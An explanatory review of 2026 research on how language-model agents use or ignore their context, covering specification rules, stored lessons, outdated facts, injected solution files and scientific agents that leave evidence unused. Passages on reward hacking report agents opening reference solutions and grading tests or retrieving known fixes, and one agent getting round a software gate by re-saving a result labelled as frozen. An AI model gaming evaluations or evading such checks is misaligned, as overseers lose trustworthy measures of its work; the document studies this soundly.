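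Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, looked at individual criteria. GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning effort, solved 22.6% of the tasks but met 76% of the criteria. They describe most failures as near-misses, which is somewhat generous, since only 281 tasks, about a fifth of the failures, fell short by exactly one criterion. Counting those as solved would raise the score to about 37%. Strict grading therefore accounts for a good part of the low score, but the model still overlooked a lot, missing about a quarter of the criteria.

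The model more often overlooks the document's rules for the answer than its subject matter. Zhong and colleagues distinguish content criteria, which cover what the answer states, from specification criteria, which cover whether the answer follows the document's own rules on format, order, checks or required actions. In one of their examples, a 40,000-token document comes with a request to log anomalies in a stream of events. Noticing that an event number is missing satisfies a content criterion. The document also requires the log to contain the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" in that case, so an answer that reports the gap without the flag fails.

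They had GPT-5.1 and a rule-based program classify the criteria separately, and kept a label only where the two agreed. Of the criteria, 55.4% concerned specification, 22.6% concerned content, and the rest were ambiguous. Of the 281 tasks that failed by a single criterion, three quarters missed one about specification. The model could have found nearly all of these rules in the supplied text, which was the source of 95.5% of the specification criteria, but only 23.3% of those criteria could be inferred from the user's question. A model that reads the document with the question in mind may therefore find the answer and miss the rules for presenting it.

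This would also explain why better searching doesn't help much. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods that retrieve or reorganise passages, or make the model check its own work. None beat giving GPT-5.1 the whole document by more than one percentage point. (The twelve scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, so they probably come from a sample, in which a difference of two or three points could be chance.)

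In their own method, the model lists the rules that the document imposes, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the list and repairs any violations. It never sees the grading criteria. This raised GPT-5.1 to 28.1%, the record mentioned above, and Gemini 3 Pro from 16.1% to 22.3%. Lists of rules from other tasks pushed the score below the starting point, and a general round of criticism using the same amount of computation brought no gain, so the document's specific rules seem to matter more than the extra computation.

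The lists covered 94.4% of the specification criteria, so the model can find the rules when told to look for them. Yet it still failed more than 70% of the tasks when given such a list. Dou and colleagues suggest training models on documents that contain unfamiliar knowledge.

### Length and position

Models may also miss the relevant rule because the text is long. Every context fits within the models' input limits, and *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) tested four open models on CL-bench without having to cut anything. The average input is about 10,400 tokens and the longest is 65,000. But long contexts may still be harder to use. Most of Dou and colleagues' models solved roughly 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the longest contexts, solving 16.2% of tasks. More reasoning effort also helped more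 on long contexts than on short ones.

However, this comparison is between different tasks, and the long ones may be harder for other reasons. Tasks that require the model to work out a law from experimental data or reason inside a simulation have the longest inputs on average, and models solve them least often, at 11.8%. By contrast, every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required applying written laws and regulations.

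*CL-bench Life* (2026), a successor built from everyday material such as group chats, personal notes and fitness logs, found no strong link between length and success. In one task, the model has to work out the final date, place and organiser of a book club dinner from a long group chat in which the members change their plans several times. Models often confused who was who. The best of ten models, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the 405 tasks. When the graders accept answers that miss some of the criteria, all the scores rise but the ranking of the models stays the same. BestHub's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports a later result of 22.2% for GPT-5.5, which suggests only slow progress.

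Shortening the context is not a reliable remedy. *Shapley Context Pruning* removes the parts of a context that it rates as least useful. On CL-bench, this lowered the scores of four of the five models and raised GPT-5.4's by a statistically insignificant quarter of a point. Pruning is likely to delete some of a manual's rules if they are scattered in places that look irrelevant to the question.

### Lessons from an agent's own past

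Agents also write documents for themselves. Some systems store records of earlier runs and put them into the context when a similar task comes up, so the agent can improve without changes to its weights. A record can be a raw history, which lists the actions and observations of an earlier successful run, or a condensed lesson, which is general advice that a model has drawn from such runs. For example, a lesson might be to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous.

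In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) damaged agents' raw histories and condensed lessons separately to see whether the agents relied on each. They emptied the histories, shuffled their steps or swapped in histories from unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, scrambled key words, replaced them with meaningless symbols or put in irrelevant remarks, such as that art expresses human creativity and emotion. The experiments covered four agent systems, 13 models and nine test environments, including simulated household chores, web shopping and mathematics.

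Damaging the raw histories greatly reduced performance on most tasks, while damaging the lessons usually made little difference. Agents given both might have ignored the lessons because the histories were more useful, so Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, on four groups of website tasks. Removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups. Replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols did almost no harm and sometimes raised success slightly, so having some text there apparently helped, whatever it contained. The pattern also appeared with newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and larger Qwen3 models were no more sensitive to the lessons than smaller ones.

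Ignoring a lesson is not always a mistake. Much of the stored advice is vague, and a capable model might well refine an unsuccessful search without being told to. Zhao and colleagues name this vagueness as one of three causes of agents ignoring lessons. Another is that the model often doesn't need past experience to answer general-knowledge questions. With Qwen3-32B on two sets of such questions, damaging either form of record changed the score by at most five points out of 100, and sometimes raised it.

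The third proposed cause is how the model processes its prompt. Zhao and colleagues used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to the output. In Qwen3-32B, the lessons contributed little whether or not they were damaged, raw histories contributed moderately, and the current run contributed most, especially in the later layers of the network. The experiment doesn't separate the kind of text from its position, so the current run may owe some of its influence to being the most recent text.

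Lessons may also affect an agent without changing its success rate, if they help in some runs and hurt in others. Zhao and colleagues examined website tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. Some agents drifted from what the user wanted towards the job that the lesson described. Others trusted a lesson about a page's layout without looking at the page, or stopped early because the lesson implied that they had finished. In such cases the agent followed its notes too readily and neglected the current page. With the two Qwen models, drift accounted for 61% to 87% of the failures.

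### Old facts beside new ones

An agent that keeps notes for long enough will have some that are out of date. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, studied this with a history of 455 numbered statements, in which a later statement replaces any earlier one it contradicts. The facts are artificial. For instance, an early statement names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd, who then becomes the correct answer.

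Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 37 of 100 questions correctly when given the full history and 97 when given only the latest relevant statement. The researchers used a different prompt for the second test and needed the correct answers to select the statements, so the gap shows only that the model can use the fact when it stands alone. The prompt's wording also had a large effect. An earlier version encouraged the model to reply "UNKNOWN" when unsure, and it did so on 46 of the 74 questions whose facts had changed, even when given only the latest statement.

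A better-controlled test kept the prompt the same and gave the model four statements for each of those 74 questions. In one version, these were the latest fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly in the first version but only 33 in the second. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger and newer model, fell from 74 to 65. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated answer, although the prompt included the rule that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones.

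The outdated facts were often true in the real world, while the replacements were absurd, such as Swedish being the official language of Japan, so the older statement usually matched what the model remembered from training. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model chose the old fact because it was old or because it was familiar. Familiarity alone does not seem to have been enough, since in the first version of the test both models accepted every absurd claim when nothing in the context contradicted it. They returned to the familiar answer only when another statement supported it. Xie and colleagues similarly found that models usually believed false passages until a second passage supported the models' own answer. Repeating the test with invented people and places, about which the model has no prior beliefs, would show how much of the effect comes from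 memory.

Adding more text made the problem worse. Poikarayil and colleagues used a keyword search to retrieve statements from the history and varied the number retrieved. Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of the questions correctly with about four statements but 32% with about 34, although the latest fact was always among them. On questions with a changed fact, the old version was also present at both sizes, so the decline came from the other statements added. This comparison is better evidence than the one in CL-bench that extra text itself does harm, because it uses the same questions throughout. The longest prompts had only 624 tokens, far less than the model can read. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend that memory systems mark replaced facts as inactive, so that the model doesn't have to choose between versions.

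## Agents that see a labelled solution and do not open it

An agent's stored notes may be vague or out of date, so ignoring them sometimes does no harm. Engländer and colleagues tested agents with an observation that was obviously valuable, a clearly labelled and complete solution to the task. The agents usually saw the solution but often carried on without using it.

### Solution injection

In solution injection, the researchers place a correct solution where the agent is likely to come across it, without changing the user's request. They used three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, which has 80 command-line tasks such as scraping data from a website; SWE-Bench Verified, which has problems to fix in Python projects; and AppWorld, which has everyday errands in simulated apps such as Spotify and Venmo. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, the solution was a file, usually named `solution.sh`,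 in the folder where the agent started. In AppWorld, it was an extra command, listed and described in the help pages alongside the ordinary ones.

Engländer and colleagues use the method to measure what they call environmental curiosity, the ability to notice and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, object to such uses of the word. They would reserve it for systems that predict how their environment will respond, improve and retain those predictions, and choose actions in order to learn. By that standard, opening `solution.sh` doesn't make an agent curious. The experiment measures only whether an agent acts on an observation it did not ask for.

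An attempt counts as a discovery if the solution appears in the output the agent receives, for example when it lists the files in its folder. It counts as an interaction if the agent then accesses the solution, such as by opening the file or calling the command. Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so the researchers ran each task up to ten times. If $c$ of the $n$ attempts at a task meet the condition, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen attempts does so is

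$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Averaging this value over all tasks gives discovery@k when $c$ counts discoveries and interaction@k when $c$ counts interactions. Pass@k, the usual measure of success, has the same form, with $c$ counting solved attempts.

Suppose an agent tries a task ten times, sees the solution in eight attempts and opens it in two. Then discovery@1 is 0.8 and interaction@1 is 0.2. Interaction@3 is $1 - 56/120 \approx 0.53$, because 56 of the 120 possible sets of three attempts include neither of the two in which the agent opened the solution. Discovery@3 is 1, because the agent missed the solution in only two attempts, so any set of three includes at least one in which it saw the solution.

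### Results on the three benchmarks

The table gives results for two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning effort and GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai. All figures are percentages of single attempts. The fifth column is interaction@1 divided by discovery@1, and the last column gives the share of tasks solved without and with the injected solution.

| Benchmark | Model | Saw the solution | Used it | Used it, among those that saw it | Solved: without → with |
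|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 45.7 | 44.5 → 55.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63.5 | 44.6 → 62.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 17.7 | 45.9 → 46.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11.0 | 63.1 → 63.5 |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40.5 → 43.1 |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 63.3 → 62.3 |

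The agents used the solution most on Terminal-Bench and hardly ever on AppWorld. On AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5% of attempts and called it in 0.5% (three of 570). Its success rate still rose by 2.6 points, so a change of that size can arise by chance, and the small gains on SWE-Bench Verified are weak evidence that the solution helped.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that in most attempts, agents ignore the solutions they discover. This is true of gpt-oss-120b on all three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench GLM-4.7 used nearly two thirds of the solutions it saw. Whether an agent uses the solution also varies between attempts at the same task. Over ten attempts at each task, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

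In one AppWorld attempt, gpt-oss-120b passed over the solution. The user wanted to send a phone message to any roommates and friends who had no Venmo account.

1. The agent called up the list of available apps, as its instructions required. The list included "solution" between the note-taking app and Splitwise, an app for sharing expenses.
2. In its reasoning, the agent copied out the whole list, including "solution". It then decided that it needed the user's contacts and opened the help page for the phone app.
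3. It noted that it had to find the contacts without a Venmo account, and read the help page for searching contacts.
4. It realised that it had to log in first, and looked up how to do so.

Each step made sense for doing the errand the ordinary way. The agent had read the list to find the apps it needed, and it never went back to the entry it hadn't been looking for.

### Tools, reasoning effort and prompts

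In the main tests, the agent could only type commands into a terminal. On SWE-Bench Verified, Engländer and colleagues also gave it a dedicated file-editing tool. They tested gpt-oss-120b and a model they had trained themselves, each in two scaffolds, Terminus and SWE-agent. Interaction fell in all four combinations. With gpt-oss-120b, it dropped from 17.4% to 11.3% in Terminus and from 16.0% to 8.4% in SWE-agent. Discovery stayed above 87% throughout, so the agents still saw the file but used it less. Perhaps agents with an editor go straight into a familiar routine of viewing and changing source code.

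The same tool improved the agents' performance on the unmodified benchmark. The specially trained model solved 40.4% of tasks in Terminus with the editor and 34.1% without it. This conflicts with the researchers' general claim that the setups with the highest interaction also perform best on the original benchmarks. A developer who chose tools by success rate alone would keep the editor and get an agent that makes less use of unexpected information.

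gpt-oss-120b used more of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified when its reasoning effort was higher. On Terminal-Bench, it used 17.7% at low effort, 36.7% at medium and 45.7% at high. On SWE-Bench Verified, the share rose from about 2% to 18%, and higher effort also made the agent far more likely to see the solution file. On AppWorld, even high effort made almost no difference.

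The wording of the prompt also affected how often the model used the solution. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used it in 23% of its Terminal-Bench attempts. Telling the model to explore its environment before starting raised this to 29%, and adding "Be curious" raised it to 30%. Telling it to investigate every file it discovered before working on the task had the largest effect, raising the rate to 37%. That prompt also gave the highest success rate on the original tasks, 44.5% compared with 40.0% for the basic prompt.

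The researchers used this strongest prompt for all their main Terminal-Bench tests, so the agents that left `solution.sh` unopened there disobeyed a direct instruction and missed a chance to use the solution.

Interaction stayed about the same at every sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. Deleting the agent's earlier reasoning from its context, if anything, slightly increased interaction.

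### Narrow and broad fine-tuning

Engländer and colleagues also trained Cohere's model Command A Reasoning on example runs by gpt-oss-120b. They trained one version on a broad range of terminal tasks, one on AppWorld tasks and one on software repairs. For each task, they kept only the shortest successful run out of five, which may itself favor agents that don't look around.

On AppWorld, the version trained on AppWorld solved 44.2% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with 34.5% for the broadly trained version. But it used the injected solution in 3.7% of attempts, compared with 6.3%, and the ordering was the same in all three training runs. Over ten attempts, the broadly trained version solved slightly more tasks. The researchers infer that narrow training makes an agent efficient at a familiar procedure but less likely to try anything else. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) draws a similar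 conclusion about agents trained with rewards for completing tasks, which explored their environments less systematically.

The Terminal-Bench results support this less strongly than they first appear to. The broadly trained version used the solution in 50.3% of attempts and the AppWorld version in 40.8%, but the AppWorld version also saw the solution less often. Once they had seen it, both used it about 63% of the time, so narrow training affected how often the agent found the solution file, not how often it used the file after finding it.

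It's also unclear whether fine-tuning made Command A Reasoning use the solution less often. The model could hardly do these tasks when trained only on general tool use, so the study has no useful baseline. On Terminal-Bench and AppWorld, the versions trained on gpt-oss-120b's runs used the solution more often than gpt-oss-120b did.

The researchers suspect that agents learn to ignore surprises because tool outputs in the example runs nearly always fit the plan. A model trained on such runs learns to request information and act on it, but gets no practice in noticing something it did not request. They tried three remedies:

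- training on runs selected for a curious first step;
- removing a file in the middle of a run and later putting it back, so that the environment changed unexpectedly;
- inserting disruptive steps from which the agent had to recover, without training it to produce those steps itself.

None of these exercises increased interaction. The explanation therefore lacks experimental support, but the failures don't refute it, since the exercises may have been unsuitable.

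### Suspicion, inability and reluctance to cheat

An agent might reasonably leave a file called `solution.sh` unopened because it suspects a trap, cannot use the contents, or regards opening the file as cheating. Engländer and colleagues tested the first two explanations directly.

To test for suspicion, they had GLM-4.7 read the attempts in which an agent saw the solution but did not use it. For every sighting, this judge received the agent's reasoning and actions over the next three turns. It assigned each attempt to one of five categories, with these results in percent:

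| What the agent's reasoning showed | gpt-oss: Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss: AppWorld | gpt-oss: SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7: Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7: AppWorld | GLM-4.7: SWE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the solution | 50.0 | 78.3 | 96.8 | 75.7 | 99.6 | 98.5 |
| A mention, but no plan to use it | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0.8 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rejection as a possible trap | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
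| Preference for its own approach | 4.9 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| A plan to use it, never carried out | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The judge never found an agent that rejected the solution as a trap. The researchers checked 50 classifications by hand, and the evidence quoted from the transcripts was correct each time. Suspicion is also a poor explanation because agents used the file more after thinking longer, and an agent that avoided it on purpose would have no obvious reason to do that.

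But the judge could classify only what the agents wrote. An agent that kept to its assigned task might have noticed the file without mentioning it, since a model can leave out something it would report if asked a broader question. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026), for example, GPT-4o mentioned a second, life-threatening finding in only 8% of radiology cases when asked for a detailed work-up of a lung nodule, but in nearly all of them when asked for every significant finding.

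In the second test, which concerned ability, Engländer and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b increasing amounts of help on Terminal-Bench. Without help, it used the solution in 37% of attempts and solved 56% of the tasks. When the researchers prompted it, at the moment of discovery, to consider whether anything it had observed could be relevant, it used the solution in 53% of attempts and solved 60% of the tasks. When they removed the file and wrote the full solution into the agent's first reasoning step, it solved 62%. With the solution in the user's request instead, it solved 76%. When the request included an instruction to look for the file and run it, the agent did so 95% of the time and solved 82% of the tasks.

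The agent was therefore able to use the solution in most cases. The message asking it to reflect is the most informative test of whether it had overlooked the file, because the message prompted it to think without telling it what to do. The rise from 37% to 53% suggests that overlooking the file explains part of the gap. If agents saw the file as often as before, about a third of those that saw it still did not use it after the message. The agent also failed 38% of the tasks when its own reasoning contained the full solution, which suggests that noticing the solution is not enough.

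These tests are weaker evidence about cheating. A user who tells an agent to run a solution file is also giving permission, so we would expect the jump to 95% if the agent had previously held back. The judge had no category for ethical objections. It would probably have classified an agent that stated such an objection as preferring its own approach, a category it rarely used, but it would have put an agent that silently acted on the objection in the first or second category.

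Changing the file name is a better test of whether agents ignore solutions because they are reluctant to cheat. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers put the solution in `README.md`, a type of file agents routinely open. The name doesn't reveal that the file contains the answer, so agents can't be avoiding it for that reason. The interaction rate was 37.5%, almost the same as for `solution.sh`. Reluctance to cheat is therefore unlikely to be the main reason agents ignore the solution on Terminal-Bench.

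On SWE-Bench Verified, every file name tested contained the word "solution". Agents used the file in 8% of attempts when it was called `SOLUTION.sh` and in 7% when it had the longest name, `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md`. More explicit labelling did not help, but without a neutral name for comparison, it is unclear from this test whether agents overlooked the file or were reluctant to use it. AppWorld, where agents used the solution least, also lacked a neutral name for comparison.

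The experiments make suspicion an unlikely cause and show that inability is at most a minor one. They do not rule out reluctance on the two benchmarks where agents ignored the solution most.

In harder versions of the Terminal-Bench test, splitting the solution across two files made no difference, but encrypting it and putting the decryption instructions in a separate file lowered interaction further, to 20%. With the encrypted solution, the agent solved only 38% of the tasks, fewer than with no solution present.

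### Newer models

Engländer and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7 and their versions of Command A Reasoning. These are all open models from 2025, not leading commercial models of 2026. The closest test of newer models comes from research on reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Researchers who study reward hacking count opening the solution as the failure.

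*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) added a folder called `admin` to 89 terminal tasks, containing the reference solution, the tests used for grading and a note explaining their purpose. Software recorded whenever an agent accessed these files. When agents were given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the solution or the tests in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. These rates are close to the 37% and 50% in the older study, but they include runs in which the agent opened only the tests. They also don't measure how many agents saw the folder and left it alone.

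The newer models sometimes wrote about whether to use what they had found. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file that contained the full reference solution. It used the file, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. After a general warning about vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol planned to avoid "leaked labels". The warning reduced its rate from 34.5% to 15.9%, but Gemini's rate rose to 59.8%. An instruction not to access solutions or tests reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to zero. So at least some of these models can leave a file unopened by choice.

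*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents read a hidden solution file in text-based games. The model that appears in both lines of research, gpt-oss-120b, read the file in 11% of runs. Grok 4.1 Fast read it in 56%, and GPT-5.4 never did. Agents had to search for the file, so GPT-5.4 may have declined to read it or may never have found it.

Some newer models search for solutions that nobody has given them. Jain's analysis for the coding company Cursor, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs on a set of past software bugs. Blocking access to the fixes lowered its score by 14 points, but lowered the older Opus 4.6's score by less than one. Looking up a fix that probably exists is different from noticing an unexpected file, and Engländer and colleagues'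 account of training would predict that an agent could be good at looking up fixes but poor at noticing such files.

The behavior does not increase steadily with newer models either. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined successful runs on the same kind of task for violations, most of which involved access to a reference solution. They found violations on 24% of tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for Claude Fable 5, but 11% for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. They do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because the solutions may have been easier to reach in some setups than in others. They did not measure how often a model saw a solution and left it unused, so it is unclear whether Astra ignored solutions, declined them or never encountered any.

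## Scientific agents that do not use their own results

An agent chooses an experiment in order to learn something, so the result is information it sought, unlike a solution file left in a folder. Ríos-García and colleagues studied what agents do with such results in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains, and examined a sample of the runs closely. In 68% of that sample, the agent gathered evidence that it never used.

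The eight domains fall into three groups. In the four workflow domains, the agent carries out a mostly familiar procedure, such as simulating molten silicon or operating a real atomic force microscope in a laboratory. In the one strategic reasoning domain, it plans how to make a molecule from chemicals it can buy. In the three domains of hypothesis-driven inquiry, it has to work out something hidden: the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the resistors in a circuit.

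Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and gpt-oss-120b (2025). They ran each model in two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. In structured tool calling, the model's programming interface separates the tool calls from the rest of its output.

### From a run to a graph

To compare traces, the long lists of messages that record each run, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn 626 of them into graphs. In a first pass, it labelled passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments (interpretations of a result), commitments or final answers. In a second pass, it connected these with labelled arrows. A test "observes" evidence, evidence "informs" a judgment or "contradicts" a hypothesis, and one hypothesis "updates to" another. The model had to support every label and arrow with a quotation and leave out any it was unsure of.

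A program then searched the graphs for predefined patterns. One pattern, evidence non-uptake, occurs when no arrow leads from a piece of evidence to any judgment, hypothesis or commitment. In one trace with this pattern, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule with the formula C₁₈H₁₄O₂.

1. The agent asked a tool for molecules with that formula and received 20 candidates, including the correct one.
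2. It wrote that it would check which candidate matched its measurements, but turned to a formula for counting rings and double bonds.
3. It wrote that it was looking back at the list for methyl esters, and simulated the spectrum of methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate.
4. It went on guessing structures one by one.

The annotating model drew no arrow from the list to anything later, which seems fair even though the agent mentioned the list twice. Methyl 9-phenanthrenecarboxylate has the formula C₁₆H₁₂O₂, so it can't have been one of the candidates.

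An agent can also keep a hypothesis that its own test has contradicted. In another run, the agent proposed an isopropyl ester, simulated its spectrum and found six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then decided that simulations can have errors and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway.

### The rates

Evidence went unused in 68% of the traces. In 71%, the agent never revised a hypothesis, and in 26% it revised one because of evidence against it. Unused evidence was most common in the workflow domains, at 82%, compared with 66% and 60% in the other two groups. The models differed considerably, as these percentages of traces show.

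| Pattern in the trace | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| A claim never tested | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No hypothesis revised | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| A hypothesis revised after refutation | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| A contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13 | 2 | 6 |

(The text accompanying these figures in the paper gives different ones, such as 88% non-uptake for both Claude and GPT-4o.)

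Non-uptake, or leaving evidence unused, is not closely tied to failure. Claude had the highest rate of non-uptake of the three models but also solved the most tasks. Agents left evidence unused most often in the workflow domains, and some of their best results were on tasks in those domains.

### What counts as unused

One reason is that a single unused result is enough to mark the whole trace. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* accordingly describes the 68% as agents ignoring evidence "at least once". The average run had between 15 and 39 agent messages, depending on the domain, and most messages bring back a result. Suppose that a run has 20 results and the agent leaves each one unused 5.5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one unused result is

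$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{20} \approx 0.68$$

so an agent that used nearly all of its evidence could produce the headline rate. Claude made more tool calls than the other models, which gave it more opportunities to leave something unused.

The labelling rules also count every tool output as evidence, even a message that a file has been saved. In a routine workflow, a result that confirms the plan may rightly change nothing, and the agent has no reason to comment on it. This probably explains part of the 82%. A better measure would count only results that should have changed what the agent did next, but someone would have to judge which results those were.

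The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing contradicted the agent. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so the Science News statement that agents used contradictory evidence to change their output "only 26 percent of the time" can mislead. For Claude, 41% of traces contained a revision after refutation and 23% contained an unresolved contradiction, though one trace can contain both.

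#### Checking the labels

Three experts reviewed the annotations of 25 traces. They agreed with the annotating model on 95.7% of items and with each other on 92.6%. The items appear to have been the labels and arrows that the model had produced, which the experts marked as correct or incorrect. Non-uptake depends on arrows that the model did not draw, so this review would not reveal cases where the model missed a real connection between a result and a later step.

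The model likely missed some uses of results because it read each trace in windows of 20 messages, which would have made it hard to connect a result to a use much later in the run. It was also told to omit doubtful arrows, which would have added to the misses. It could also have drawn an arrow for a result that the agent mentioned but did not use.

The experts also rarely agreed about which items were wrong. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.067, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that kappa falls when nearly every item is correct, and prefer a version that adjusts for this, which gives 0.853. Still, one expert rejected about one arrow in eight and another rejected almost none.

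### Model and scaffold as causes

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute 41.4% of the explained variance in success to the model and 1.5% to the scaffold. They conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the failures. The figures come from a statistical model of the chance $p$ that an agent succeeds, which in simplified form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \lambda_g K + \psi_g R + \gamma_s + \dots$$

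$K$ and $R$ are the language model's abilities in that domain, estimated from multiple-choice questions on knowledge and reasoning. Their weights, $\lambda_g$ and $\psi_g$, vary with the domain and difficulty $g$. The term $\gamma_s$ is the effect of scaffold $s$, and the terms left out cover the task, its difficulty and the detail of the tool descriptions. The share credited to the language model is the variance that comes from $K$ and $R$. (An appendix puts this share at 45.2%, with a 90% interval from 41.4% to 48.8%, so the published headline matches the bottom of the interval.)

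The scaffold term is the same for all three language models, which hides a large difference between them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at the easiest level of each domain, with ReAct first and structured tool calling second.

| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular structure from spectra | 42 / 25 | 2 / 6 | 4 / 6 |
| Ions in a solution | 60 / 56 | 6 / 6 | 16 / 16 |
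| Resistor circuits | 73 / 73 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 47 |
| Planning a synthesis | 85 / 88 | 75 / 85 | 5 / 78 |
| Atomic force microscope | 100 / 100 | 60 / 20 | 0 / 20 |
| Molecular simulation | 53 / 80 | 7 / 13 | 7 / 60 |
| Molecules on surfaces | 100 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Predicting material properties | 73 / 100 | 73 / 53 | 0 / 80 |

Averaged over the eight domains, gpt-oss-120b solved 7% of these tasks with ReAct and 51% with tool calling. For each of the other two models, the averages with the two scaffolds differed by less than five points. gpt-oss-120b often wrote malformed output, such as ReAct responses without closing tags. Ríos-García and colleagues deliberately didn't add software to repair it, so the choice of scaffold could determine whether an agent using this model worked at all.

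The comparison also covers only two simple scaffolds but three models that differ widely in ability, and a factor that varies little in an experiment can explain little of the variance. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that they left out more elaborate designs, such as separate planners or several agents that debate.

There is even less evidence about reasoning than about success. All 626 graphs come from ReAct runs, so they can't show whether the scaffold affects agents' use of evidence. gpt-oss-120b nearly always failed in that scaffold, so its 35% is hard to interpret. The study's evidence on behavior in both scaffolds comes from 773 traces of Claude and GPT-4o that experts labelled by hand. Most kinds of behavior varied more between models than between scaffolds, but Claude stated a plan 240 times with ReAct and 34 times with tool calling.

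Later systems try to enforce better habits through the scaffold. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a protocol that makes an agent record its hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief. An agent that only planned its work never recorded a revised belief, while under the protocol every change of belief pointed to specific evidence. A scaffold can therefore change what the agent writes, but it is harder to establish whether the evidence drives the belief. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which draws on 35 research projects carried out by agents, warns that "A gate that asks for a form produces the form." In one project, the software blocked an attempt to freeze a result, and the model saved the result again, labelled as frozen.

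### Starting from an earlier run

If agents fail because they start badly, a good start should help. To test this, Ríos-García and colleagues chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Before the agent began, they placed part of an earlier run in its history, either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The software repeated the tool calls so that the results were current, and the agent continued as though it had taken those steps itself. Agents attempted each task 15 times in each condition.

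In the workflow domains, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate above the usual level. In synthesis planning, ion analysis and molecule identification, early steps helped little, and success rose only when the agent received nearly the whole run. Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness lies in the model. It does suggest that the agents need more than a promising first step. They also claim that the same reasoning patterns persist when agents receive a nearly complete successful run, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it measured success.

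The failed runs are more informative about how agents treat their context. Agents that received nearly all of a failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time in ion analysis and molecule identification, compared with at least 40% when predicting material properties. Ríos-García and colleagues infer that agents anchor on mistaken reasoning in their history. If so, the agents that did not use their own measurements relied heavily on their own earlier conclusions. The drop in ion analysis may also be partly due to the limited sample, which is used up as agents repeat a failed analysis.

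### Newer models and known answers

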